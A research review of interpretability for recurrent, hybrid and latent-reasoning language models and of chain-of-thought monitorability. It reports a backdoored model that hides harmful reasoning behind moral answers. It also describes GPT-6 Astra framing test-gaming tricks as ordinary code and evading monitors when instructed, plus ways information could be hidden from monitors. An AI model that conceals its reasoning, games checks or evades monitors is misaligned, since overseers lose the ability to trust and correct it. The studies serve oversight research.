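Researchers could still edit facts in Mamba with ROME, a method from the transformer literature. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix so that, for example, the model names England instead of France as the country Emmanuel Macron leads. A good edit must also hold when the prompt is rephrased and leave similar facts unchanged. On 2,000 such edits, ROME scored well over a range of early and middle layers, and it worked on any of three matrices in Mamba's layers. Editing the matrix that produces a layer's final output gave the best results. Edits to the gate matrix were less reliable and failed suddenly at some middle layers, while early-layer edits to the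 matrix that feeds the recurrence often failed on rephrased prompts.

Another test replaced each model's whole computation from subject to answer with a single linear function. This reproduced more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. By this measure, the two models store facts in about equally simple ways.

### A circuit for tracking names

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit that a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Researchers had already studied this task in GPT-2. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text stops before saying who Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to. The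 next word should be "Lucas", the only name mentioned just once. The model got about 96% of such prompts right.

To find the layers that move names between tokens, the researchers first blocked all task-relevant communication between tokens. They then restored it one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Before the recurrent update, each Mamba layer runs a short convolution that blends a token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Further tests suggested that in layer 39 this convolution moves each name one position to the right, so the recurrent part receives "Isaac" at the comma that follows it. They also suggested that the layer then delivers the answer only at the last token.

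Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also changed which name the model chose. They averaged the input to the recurrent part of layer 39 for each name, then subtracted the current name's average and added another name's. This switched the model's preference to the new name over 95% of the time. Averages for the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but they did not work in the fourth and fifth positions, where a name appears for the second time. The layer therefore seems to receive a different signal for a repeated name.

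This comes closer than the steering results to explaining how a model uses its recurrent state, but the explanation is incomplete. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the names shift by one position, how earlier layers mark a repeated name, or how later layers turn the result into a word. They also didn't run the full analysis on a transformer of the same size, so they can't say which architecture takes more work to understand.

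### Unrolling the recurrence into attention weights

Attention weights give analysts an easy way to start tracing information, because they show how much each token draws on every earlier one. Mamba does not compute such weights explicitly, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to recover them. Consider one channel of a Mamba layer, with a single number $x_t$ as its input at each step. A readout vector $C_t$ turns the channel's state into an output, $y_t = C_t S_t$. Unrolled from an empty state, the linear update makes $S_t$ a sum of the inputs so far, each multiplied by its own factor $B_j$ and by every later factor $A$. Every output is therefore a weighted sum of those inputs:

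$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \quad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$

The number $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, as in attention. The derivation is exact for this step because the factors depend on the inputs but not on the state. A nonlinear recurrent network has no such general formula.

Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. Half of the state survives the second step ($A_2 = 0.5$) and nine-tenths survives the third ($A_3 = 0.9$). The state goes from 4 to $0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$ and then to $0.9 \times 4 + 1 = 4.6$. The weights divide this total among the tokens:

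| Token | Input | Weight at step 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

An attention layer would still hold the 4, the 2 and the 1 as separate entries in its cache. The recurrent layer holds only 4.6, which many other inputs could have produced. To trace the number's origin, an analyst has to recompute the factors from the text and multiply them out. This is a modest extra step with the text and the model, but it is impossible with only a saved state.

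A Mamba layer also has far more weight matrices to examine than an attention layer. An attention layer has one per head, while a Mamba layer has one for every number in the state of every channel. One small Mamba image model has 384 channels, compared with 3 heads in a similar transformer. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has about 1,000 times as many matrices overall. They average the matrices over channels to get a readable map, which can hide differences between channels.

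Ali and colleagues tested these maps mainly on image classifiers. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, blacking out those pixels first should quickly lower the classifier's accuracy. On this test, maps of the raw weights scored 17.3 for Mamba and 20.7 for the transformer, where lower is better. With a more elaborate method, the transformer did better, scoring 15.4 to Mamba's 16.6. When the least relevant pixels were blacked out first, so that higher scores were better, the transformer scored higher with every method. They warn that such scores can compare explanations of one model but can't rank models by how explainable they are. Mamba may just be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. The results still suggest that the recovered weights are useful in roughly the same way as attention weights.

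### Why cutting a single connection fails

In a transformer, analysts can test an attention weight by setting its score to minus infinity. This stops information from passing directly from one particular token to a later one in that head and leaves everything else in place. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent in Mamba by subtracting token $j$'s computed contribution from the output at token $t$, but the model could often still access token $j$.

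The reason was the convolution, which covers four tokens in Mamba-2.8b, so the inputs to the recurrence at the next three positions also contain information about token $j$. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, which makes it difficult to calculate how much of each input to subtract. The weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are exact, but they apply to inputs that already mix neighbouring tokens. With the shifted names in layer 39, for example, an analyst who traced the weights back from the answer would arrive at a comma or another neighbouring word instead of the name.

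Sen Sharma and colleagues instead used a less precise method. Across ten neighbouring layers, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hid the token from all later tokens. The results broadly matched earlier findings on GPT models. Hiding the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to half. Layers 43 to 48 carried information about the subject forward. Because the method hides a token from all later positions at once, the researchers could not isolate the role of the last token, as earlier work on transformers had.

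The convolution is part of Mamba's design, but recurrence does not require one. Delta-rule layers add another complication because a later token with a similar key partly erases what an earlier token wrote. The earlier token's remaining contribution then depends on the keys of all the tokens since, as well as on how quickly the state decays.

### Reading the state of hybrid models

Recent work has moved to hybrid models, in particular Qwen3.5, whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used on transformers, learn a large dictionary of vectors and represent each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each vector stands for something a person can recognize. But a Gated DeltaNet layer adds a matrix, $k_t v_t^\top$, to its state at every token, and the vectors in an ordinary dictionary don't have the right shape to replace it.

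In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a dictionary on the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters), using matrices with the same form as these updates. Some entries had recognizable triggers, such as punctuation next to list numbers or fragments of a proper name that the text had just introduced. To test the dictionary, Young replaced a single update with the closest dictionary entry and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than removing the update did.

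Doing better than a missing update is a low bar. In the layer where the method worked best, the typical error was still more than a third of the error from deleting the update. In the two other layers it was around 70%. A stronger result concerns prediction. If someone adds a small matrix $\varepsilon v w^\top$ to the state at one token, its effect on the score of a given word at a later token $t$ is approximately proportional to

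$G \,\langle w, q_t \rangle \,\langle v, u \rangle$

Here $G$ is the share of the state that the decay factors have preserved since the change, $q_t$ is the query that reads the state, and $u$ is the vector the model uses to score the word. For the eight entries Young checked, this formula typically accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured effects. An analyst can therefore predict how at least some changes to a recurrent state will affect the output.

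Young also used the formula to steer the model. Enlarged edits at three consecutive positions made target words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in every continuation, up from a third of continuations. Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, although Young believes Young's experiment is the first to steer the stored state in such layers. Young added a way to choose an edit by calculating its effect.

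The method worked less well in larger models. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, replacing updates with dictionary entries did no better than chance. The match between entries and the model's real updates also fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.15 at 4 billion parameters and 0.09 at 27 billion, where 1 is a perfect match. A different version of the dictionary did yield features at 4 billion that changed how often the model started a new line, so the larger state is at least partly readable. Young attributes the failed replacements to how the dictionary was trained, which further work might fix.

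*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* tested the KV cache and the recurrent state separately in two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba layers. When looking up items in an earlier text, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy with only the cache and none with only the state. Following instructions about how to respond depended on the recurrent state instead. If the text said to answer only in a certain language, models with only the state kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy at following the instruction, while models with only the cache followed it about 1% of the time.

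A model with only the cache could still name the language it was supposed to use. When it was told to answer only in French and then asked which language it should answer in, it replied "French", in English. The researchers then paired the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from the first text in the language the second text had asked for. This is better evidence than deleting the cache or the state, because both came from normal runs.

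For an auditor, this means that a hybrid model can use one store to report its instructions and another to follow them. Someone checking whether earlier text has given a model a certain persona would need to examine the recurrent state, which is harder to trace back to particular words than the other store. The recurrent state also seems to keep the gist of a text without the details. After reading a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state tended to report, wrongly, that "sleep" had been on it. The researchers tested the effects of each store, not everything it contains, and left probing for later work.

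The two kinds of layer also work together. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) describes a test in which switching off attention in Qwen3.5 did more damage to retrieval, while switching off the recurrent layers did more damage to general text prediction. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers construct the query that attention uses to search its cache. These findings are compatible with the experiments on separated memories, because the recurrent layers in those experiments still processed the question normally after losing their state from the earlier text. An analyst who looked only at a hybrid's attention weights would see which entry the model retrieved, but not how the recurrent layers constructed the query.

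There is much less evidence from frontier-scale hybrids. The successful experiments on reading and swapping states used models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether the same tools would work on a model such as Kimi K3. According to *STEPQuant* (2026), K3's Kimi Delta Attention layers follow the same gated delta rule as Gated DeltaNet. The mathematics of Young's method should therefore largely apply to K3, but the dictionary would first have to work on larger models than it has so far.

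## Experiments on models that reason in vectors

A recurrent language model such as Mamba still has to write out any long reasoning as text. Latent chain-of-thought models carry that reasoning in vectors, so a monitor has no reasoning text to read. Researchers have trained small models of this kind alongside matched models that reason in text, which makes it possible to measure how much a monitor loses without the text.

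### How a latent chain of thought works

Suppose John writes 20 pages a day and wants to know how long three books of 400 pages will take him. A model that reasons in text writes 3 × 400 = 1,200, then 1,200 / 20 = 60, then the answer. A latent model writes only "The answer is 60". Before answering it runs a fixed number of steps, six in most of these experiments, without choosing a token. At each step its final vector becomes the next input:

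$z_k = g(F(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}))$

Here $x$ is the question and $F$ gives the last layer's vector at the latest position. In COCONUT, $g$ leaves this vector unchanged, while CODI passes it through a small trained network.

Nobody knows in advance what the vectors should contain, so training starts from written solutions. COCONUT begins with a model that reasons in text and replaces its written steps with vectors in stages, until none are left. CODI trains one network to reason both in text and in vectors. When the network reasons in vectors, training pushes its activations just before the answer towards those it has at the same point after written reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. Researchers can later use the decoder to put the vectors into words. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*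 (2026) mixes text and vectors, using a small gate that selects at every step whether the model writes a token or continues with a vector.

### Detecting reliance on a hint

The closest comparison of written and latent reasoning comes from Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*. They used versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Without hints, the models had these accuracies:

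| Reasoning | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

On math problems, latent reasoning gave more than four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the model that didn't reason did best.

The researchers then added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A model relied on the hint if the hint changed its answer:

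$Y = 1 \text{ if } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} \ne \hat{y}_{\text{no hint}} \text{ and } \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} = y_{\text{hint}}, \text{ otherwise } 0$

The hints were correct, so the monitor had to tell whether the model took its answer from the hint or would have reached it anyway. If the hints had been wrong, a model that repeated one would almost always have changed its answer, and a monitor could have found every case just by comparing the answer with the hint.

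The original latent models were poor subjects because hints lowered their accuracy in mathematics (CODI's fell from 55.5% to 30.7%). Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further to use hints. Afterwards, every model answered over 93% of questions correctly with a hint, while accuracy without one hardly changed. The researchers saved versions of the models during this training to compare models that relied on hints to different degrees.

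Each monitor had access only to the run with the hint. One was Qwen3-14B, an off-the-shelf language model that judged the written reasoning. Another was a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which read the visible text, sometimes along with tokens that the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder had extracted from the vectors. The last was a probe on the activations at the answer, which learned how much weight to give each token and layer.

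The measure of success was AUROC, the ranking score that Paulo and colleagues used for their probes. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a monitor scores two borrowed answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and two independent ones at 0.7 and 0.2, the borrowed answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one borrowed and one independent answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a particular threshold.

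Ferreira and colleagues plot the scores for the original datasets, and list the scores for two new datasets along with the change. Subtracting the change gives the averages in the first three columns of figures:

| Task and reasoning | Visible text | Text plus logit lens | Probe | Probe, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, none | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, written | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
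| Mathematics, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics, SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Common sense, none | 0.71 | – | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Common sense, written | 0.68 | – | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Common sense, CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Common sense, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, losing the written reasoning lowered a text monitor's performance by about 0.11, and the logit lens recovered most of that loss. The probe did about equally well on every kind of model. On common-sense tasks, written reasoning gave the text monitor no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text or vectors.

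The researchers attribute the difference between tasks to contradictions in the text. In one mathematics example, the written steps end at 80, but the model answers 60. In mathematics, such mismatches occurred in 79% of the cases where a model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions the rates were 26% and 7%, because a model can usually find plausible reasons for whatever option the hint suggests. When the researchers created mismatches by pairing the hint-reliant answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

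SIM-CoT's decoder did not improve monitoring on either task, although researchers might have expected it to help most. On common-sense questions, it turned every vector into an uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

Because the hints were correct, a model counted as relying on one only when it would have got the question wrong by itself. A monitor could therefore score well by recognizing hard questions, without detecting copying. In mathematics, the fine-tuned monitor scored 0.87 on the model that doesn't reason, although it saw only the question, the hint and an answer. The probes may also have relied partly on recognizing hard questions.

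Reasoning mode also mattered more on new data than the main conclusion suggests. On the new common-sense dataset, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, to near chance, but by only about 0.05 for the other two models.

The experiment is also far from the case that worries people most. The mathematics problems took about three written steps on average and the common-sense questions about two. Six latent steps through this 16-layer model make an unread path of roughly 100 layers, about as many as a single pass through a very large transformer. The models followed hints because the researchers had trained them to, and no model had an incentive to hide its reliance on them. The probes and fine-tuned monitors also needed labelled examples, which an overseer looking for deception usually doesn't have. The researchers obtained theirs by running each question with and without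 its hint.

### Whether the answer depends on the vectors

The poor decoding on common sense may occur because models often don't need their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ended latent reasoning early in COCONUT and CODI models. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps, while models that reason in text needed 47–98% of their written steps. Models trained on the same data but answering immediately did about as well. The latent models' high scores probably come more from the written solutions used in training than from any reasoning in the vectors.

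In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the latent steps from COCONUT and CODI versions of GPT-2, a small language model. COCONUT's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a logic task. CODI's arithmetic accuracy fell from 41.8% to 25.6%.

Even a large drop in accuracy when a model's vectors are removed does not prove that the vectors contain reasoning. *CALR* (2026) describes tests on RoT, a visual latent reasoner whose accuracy fell from 43% to 1% when the researchers removed its vectors. Accuracy stayed at 42% when they substituted vectors from a different problem, and at 43% when they used the same constant vectors for every problem. The model needed something in those positions, but it did not have to come from the problem being solved. An overseer who ran only the deletion test would have wrongly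 concluded that the vectors contained reasoning about the problem.

### Turning vectors back into steps

When models do use their vectors, decoding them with the logit lens often gives sensible intermediate results. In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Decoding COCONUT's vectors gives 30, 40 and 70 in order, with other tokens in between.

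To test this at scale, they listed the ten likeliest tokens for each vector and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution. They found a complete solution for 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, but found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time. In these searches, numbers could also come from the question. When they had to come from the vectors alone, the share of correct answers with a complete solution fell to 8–17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly show the result of a step and not the numbers that went into it.

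An overseer usually has no known solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which calculation produced a decoded number, then change the question to test the guess. For example, if the question says Carmen solves three crosswords and the decoded number is 30, changing three to four should change the 30 to 40. In the most readable model, every step of a solution passed all three such checks for 67% of correct answers. The success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, which an overseer most needs to understand. Switching COCONUT from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model also lowered the success rate by up to 49 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the vectors may be readable only because training used written solutions.

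Aswal and colleagues question whether such patterns reveal a mechanism. They trained a control model on COCONUT's curriculum but replaced the vectors with fixed learned tokens, so no latent step received the previous step's output as its input. Correct intermediate numbers appeared in this model's activations more often than in CODI's. The control also reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that COCONUT searches several paths at once. Both patterns can therefore arise without the recurrence that had been used to explain them.

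A second test by Aswal and colleagues gives better evidence that the arithmetic vectors affect the answer. They ran a model on one problem and inserted all its latent activations into a run on another. In COCONUT and CODI, this restored the first problem's output better than inserting the question's activations did. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports better reasoning after changing latent vectors along directions that its probes identified, and calls the vectors "semantic reasoning blueprints". Both papers give evidence that the vectors can influence answers, but Aswal and colleagues are more cautious about how much a readable pattern proves, and the controls support their caution.

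A trained decoder can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes FLaRe, a method in which the model produces a block of vectors that a decoder can turn into a written solution. In one version, the decoded solutions reached the right answer 61.3% of the time, but the model was right only 50.7% of the time when it answered from the same vectors. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder writes one token at a time and can turn an imprecise vector into a well-formed solution. An auditor reading the decoded text would therefore see the decoder's corrections as well as the model's reasoning. *Lapras* (2026), on time-series models, avoids a separate decoder by using the model's own output layer to decode vectors, but its readable example is a single case study.

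### A probe for concealed misconduct

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested whether a probe could detect harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer. Ramjee trained a COCONUT-style GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The model learned to reason immorally but give a moral answer when the prompt contained a trigger token. A second token made the model give the immoral answer, but only if the first was also present. The model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with neither token, 91.7% with only the first and 12.4% with both.

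Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether the probes could distinguish armed prompts from ordinary ones. Nearly all the answers in the test were moral, so they were little help in identifying the armed prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.951 on the first latent vector and fell steadily to 0.651 on the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as planning followed by suppression and recommends that monitors concentrate on early vectors.

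A simpler explanation is that the probe detected only a fading trace of the arming token, which was present in every positive example and absent from every negative one, in both training and testing. Ramjee's design stops the probe from relying on the release token but not on the arming token. Adding a third token with no learned effect would help to separate the two explanations. The behaviour still shows that a latent model can carry a harmful disposition that its answers rarely reveal.

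### Reading the loops of Huginn

The looped transformer Huginn has two opening blocks, a core of four blocks that it loops, and two closing blocks called the coda. With 16 loops, each token passes through $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ blocks.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn short sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer without writing any working. They decoded its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through the two closing blocks. The result depended heavily on where they looked:

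| Block in the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "clarification" |
| Fourth | "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Each lens returned numbers at one block and irrelevant or general words at the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block is unusual because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. An auditor who used only one lens would have seen meaningful output appear and disappear with every loop.

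To look for ordered steps, Lu and colleagues tracked how highly the lenses ranked the intermediate and final results of 67 sums that the model got right. If the model multiplies before adding in 2 × 3 + 1, the 6 should rise in the rankings before the 7. Both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. In most examples the order reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was rechecking the answer, but they did not test this. Extra loops also helped little on harder problems. The evidence for a readable chain of steps was therefore weak. However, sums this short may not need separate steps, and the researchers acknowledge that their tools could have missed a subtler process.

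Later work suggests that the tools were part of the problem. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that measures how small changes in one state affect a later state, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$

Multiplying the state $h_v$ by this matrix predicts its contribution to the later state $h_t$, which the model's output layer converts into tokens. On Huginn, the lens worked only if the two states were within about two loops of each other. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each loop and found, throughout the recurrence, concepts that could be put into words. Changing the states along the directions these lenses identified changed the model's output as predicted.

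Wang and Reid ran the same tests on Ouro, which loops 48 layers four times. A riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot made "Italy" readable inside the loops, although the prompt never names it. The concept was present on both sides of the boundary between two loops, but a lens fitted across that boundary lost it. They attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to be decodable into tokens. The next loop then encodes the content again in its own way. They also warn that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last loop's state and gives no error, so an auditor could miss the earlier loops.

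These results show that a looped model's state can contain readable concepts, but not that the model works through a problem in steps a person could follow.

### What probes and text monitors each recover

A probe of a model's activations can detect a hint's influence when the written reasoning does not show it. For the common-sense model with written reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues' probe scored 0.81, compared with 0.68 for their text monitor.

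The type of probe matters, however. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to judge from CODI's vectors whether a given number appears in a problem's reference solution. On the GPT-2 version, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear probe reached 68.3%. As with onion representations, the linear probe's failure did not mean that the information was absent. The team's reader, a compact transformer that compares each candidate number with the vectors, reached 76.2%. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained to answer questions about the vectors did about as well, at 76.3%, but needed hundreds of times as much computation.

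Wang and colleagues also used their reader to check messages that one model sends another as a KV cache. The reader compared the facts in the cache with the sender's public statement, and in an artificial test it detected 93.1% of substituted messages at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. But the reader works from a compressed version of the cache, and the researchers prove that compression removes some changes to a message. A sender who knew the method could use those changes to hide information.

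Reading text requires much less preparation than training a probe. In mathematics, Qwen3-14B scored 0.88 on written reasoning without any training on labelled cases, close to the probe's 0.91. A person reading the text can also check the step that contradicts the answer, while the probe returns only a score. When Ferreira and colleagues limited the monitors to the reasoning itself, text monitors mostly beat probes on written mathematics but lost to them on latent mathematics.

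A developer who replaces written reasoning with vectors may therefore still be able to use probes to detect problems for which labelled examples exist. Problems that nobody thought to label are harder to detect this way, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, whereas a person reading a written chain of thought can notice something unexpected.

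## Monitoring evidence from deployed frontier models

The latent reasoners in these experiments were small research models that nobody uses for real work. GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly loops some of its layers. OpenAI's published measurements show that monitors read its chain of thought less well than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people linked this difference to the looping. OpenAI disputes the link, and the published figures can't establish whether it exists.

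### How developers measure monitorability

Melody Guan and colleagues published OpenAI's intervention, process and outcome-property tests in December 2025. A second model acts as the monitor, and the researchers check its answers against known results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of all three types, including an intervention test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question, a process test on math problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and an outcome-property test on coding tasks where researchers can reliably detect cheating.

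The usual score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, multiplies two rates:

$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that it clears. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 coding runs. A monitor that flags 16 of those 20 and clears 72 of the other 80 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses only the TPR for process tests, so it doesn't penalize false alarms there.

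Intervention tests compare runs with and without an intervention, such as the hint in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it would not have occurred without it. This leaves out hints that affect the reasoning but not the result, so a high score doesn't mean the chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the model.

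Monitoring results also depend on what the monitor can see. OpenAI compares a monitor that reads only the chain of thought, one that sees only the model's actions and outputs, and one that sees both. Actions are often enough to catch destructive behavior, but they are much less useful for detecting a model that deliberately does badly on a test, since the same failure could be unintentional.

### The report of recurrent depth and OpenAI's reply

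On 1 September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. According to Hashim, the report immediately alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood Research's paper on NLS depth, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

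Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that Pachocki also said monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details of Astra's design.

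If the figure covers a whole response, Astra can't be reasoning for thousands of steps in vectors, because a model that did so would be far more than twice as deep as GPT-4. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a depth. The ratio also doesn't directly compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model against which OpenAI measured the fall in monitorability.

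OpenAI disclosed that drop on 3 September, when it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop among the most important facts about the launch, alongside the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Shorter and less informative reasoning

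OpenAI first tested Astra without trying to make it evade anything. A monitor given only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor given both the chain of thought and the actions also scored lower, but one given only the actions scored higher.

Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. It more often produced a very short or empty chain of thought, and in three of the test environments the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of equal length. When both models used the "medium" reasoning setting, at which Astra writes much less than Sol, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. Comparing chains of equal length shows whether Astra's words are less informative, while comparing the models at the same setting is closer to an overseer's situation, since an overseer has to work with whatever the model writes.

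Length did not fully explain the difference, because Astra remained harder to monitor at longer lengths in a test of destructive actions and in the test that adds a patient's opinion. In these cases, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it. On short chains in the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a trick for passing the checks as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

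The improvement in action-only monitoring is only partly encouraging. In two environments, Astra's final answers acknowledged the intervention more often, which is a real gain. In another, the score rose because Astra hid a leak of confidential figures less skilfully than Sol did. Two further gains came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Some of these results rest on little data. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if at least three runs show the behaviour, and one apparent difference between the models depended mainly on two missed cases. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so part of the gap could come from the choice of monitor if a model reads its own style of reasoning more easily than another model's.

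OpenAI also tested Astra adversarially by giving it reasons or instructions to evade monitoring. Detection was weaker than for Sol, especially when the monitor had access only to the chain of thought. Astra didn't seem able to conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, and OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that don't require a chain of thought. However, a task such as sabotaging a large program may require a chain of thought but no incriminating text, so the risk may extend to some tasks that do require one.

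### Control over the chain of thought

A monitor can trust written reasoning more if the model can't easily change how it reasons on request. To measure this, OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Short chains are easier to control, so the comparison in the table covers only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, ran its own version and also measured how well the models do mathematics without writing any reasoning:

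| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction, OpenAI's test | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the instruction, AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem solved without written reasoning | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two control tests give very different percentages for Sol, so the absolute numbers mean little, but both tests show a large increase from Sol to Astra.

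In one example, the researchers told the models to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to comply but did not, while Astra complied at once and got the right answer. In another, they asked a history question and told the models to think about anything other than the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, although nothing it had written led to the answer.

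Greater control gives a model the means to mislead a monitor, but it doesn't consistently lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares control and monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the type of instruction and the type of monitorability test. An overseer therefore can't infer how much a monitor will miss from Astra's increase in control alone.

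AISI also found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than Sol's and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though people can generally still follow it. Outside evaluators often receive only summaries of the reasoning, and in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of these summaries were missing. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

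### How much models can do without writing

The last row of the table gives each model's time horizon, which is how long people need to solve the competition math problems that the model gets right half of the time. In AISI's test, the model had to answer without writing any reasoning, so the horizon indicates how hard a problem it can solve without producing reasoning that a monitor could read. Astra's horizon is about half an hour, more than eight times Sol's.

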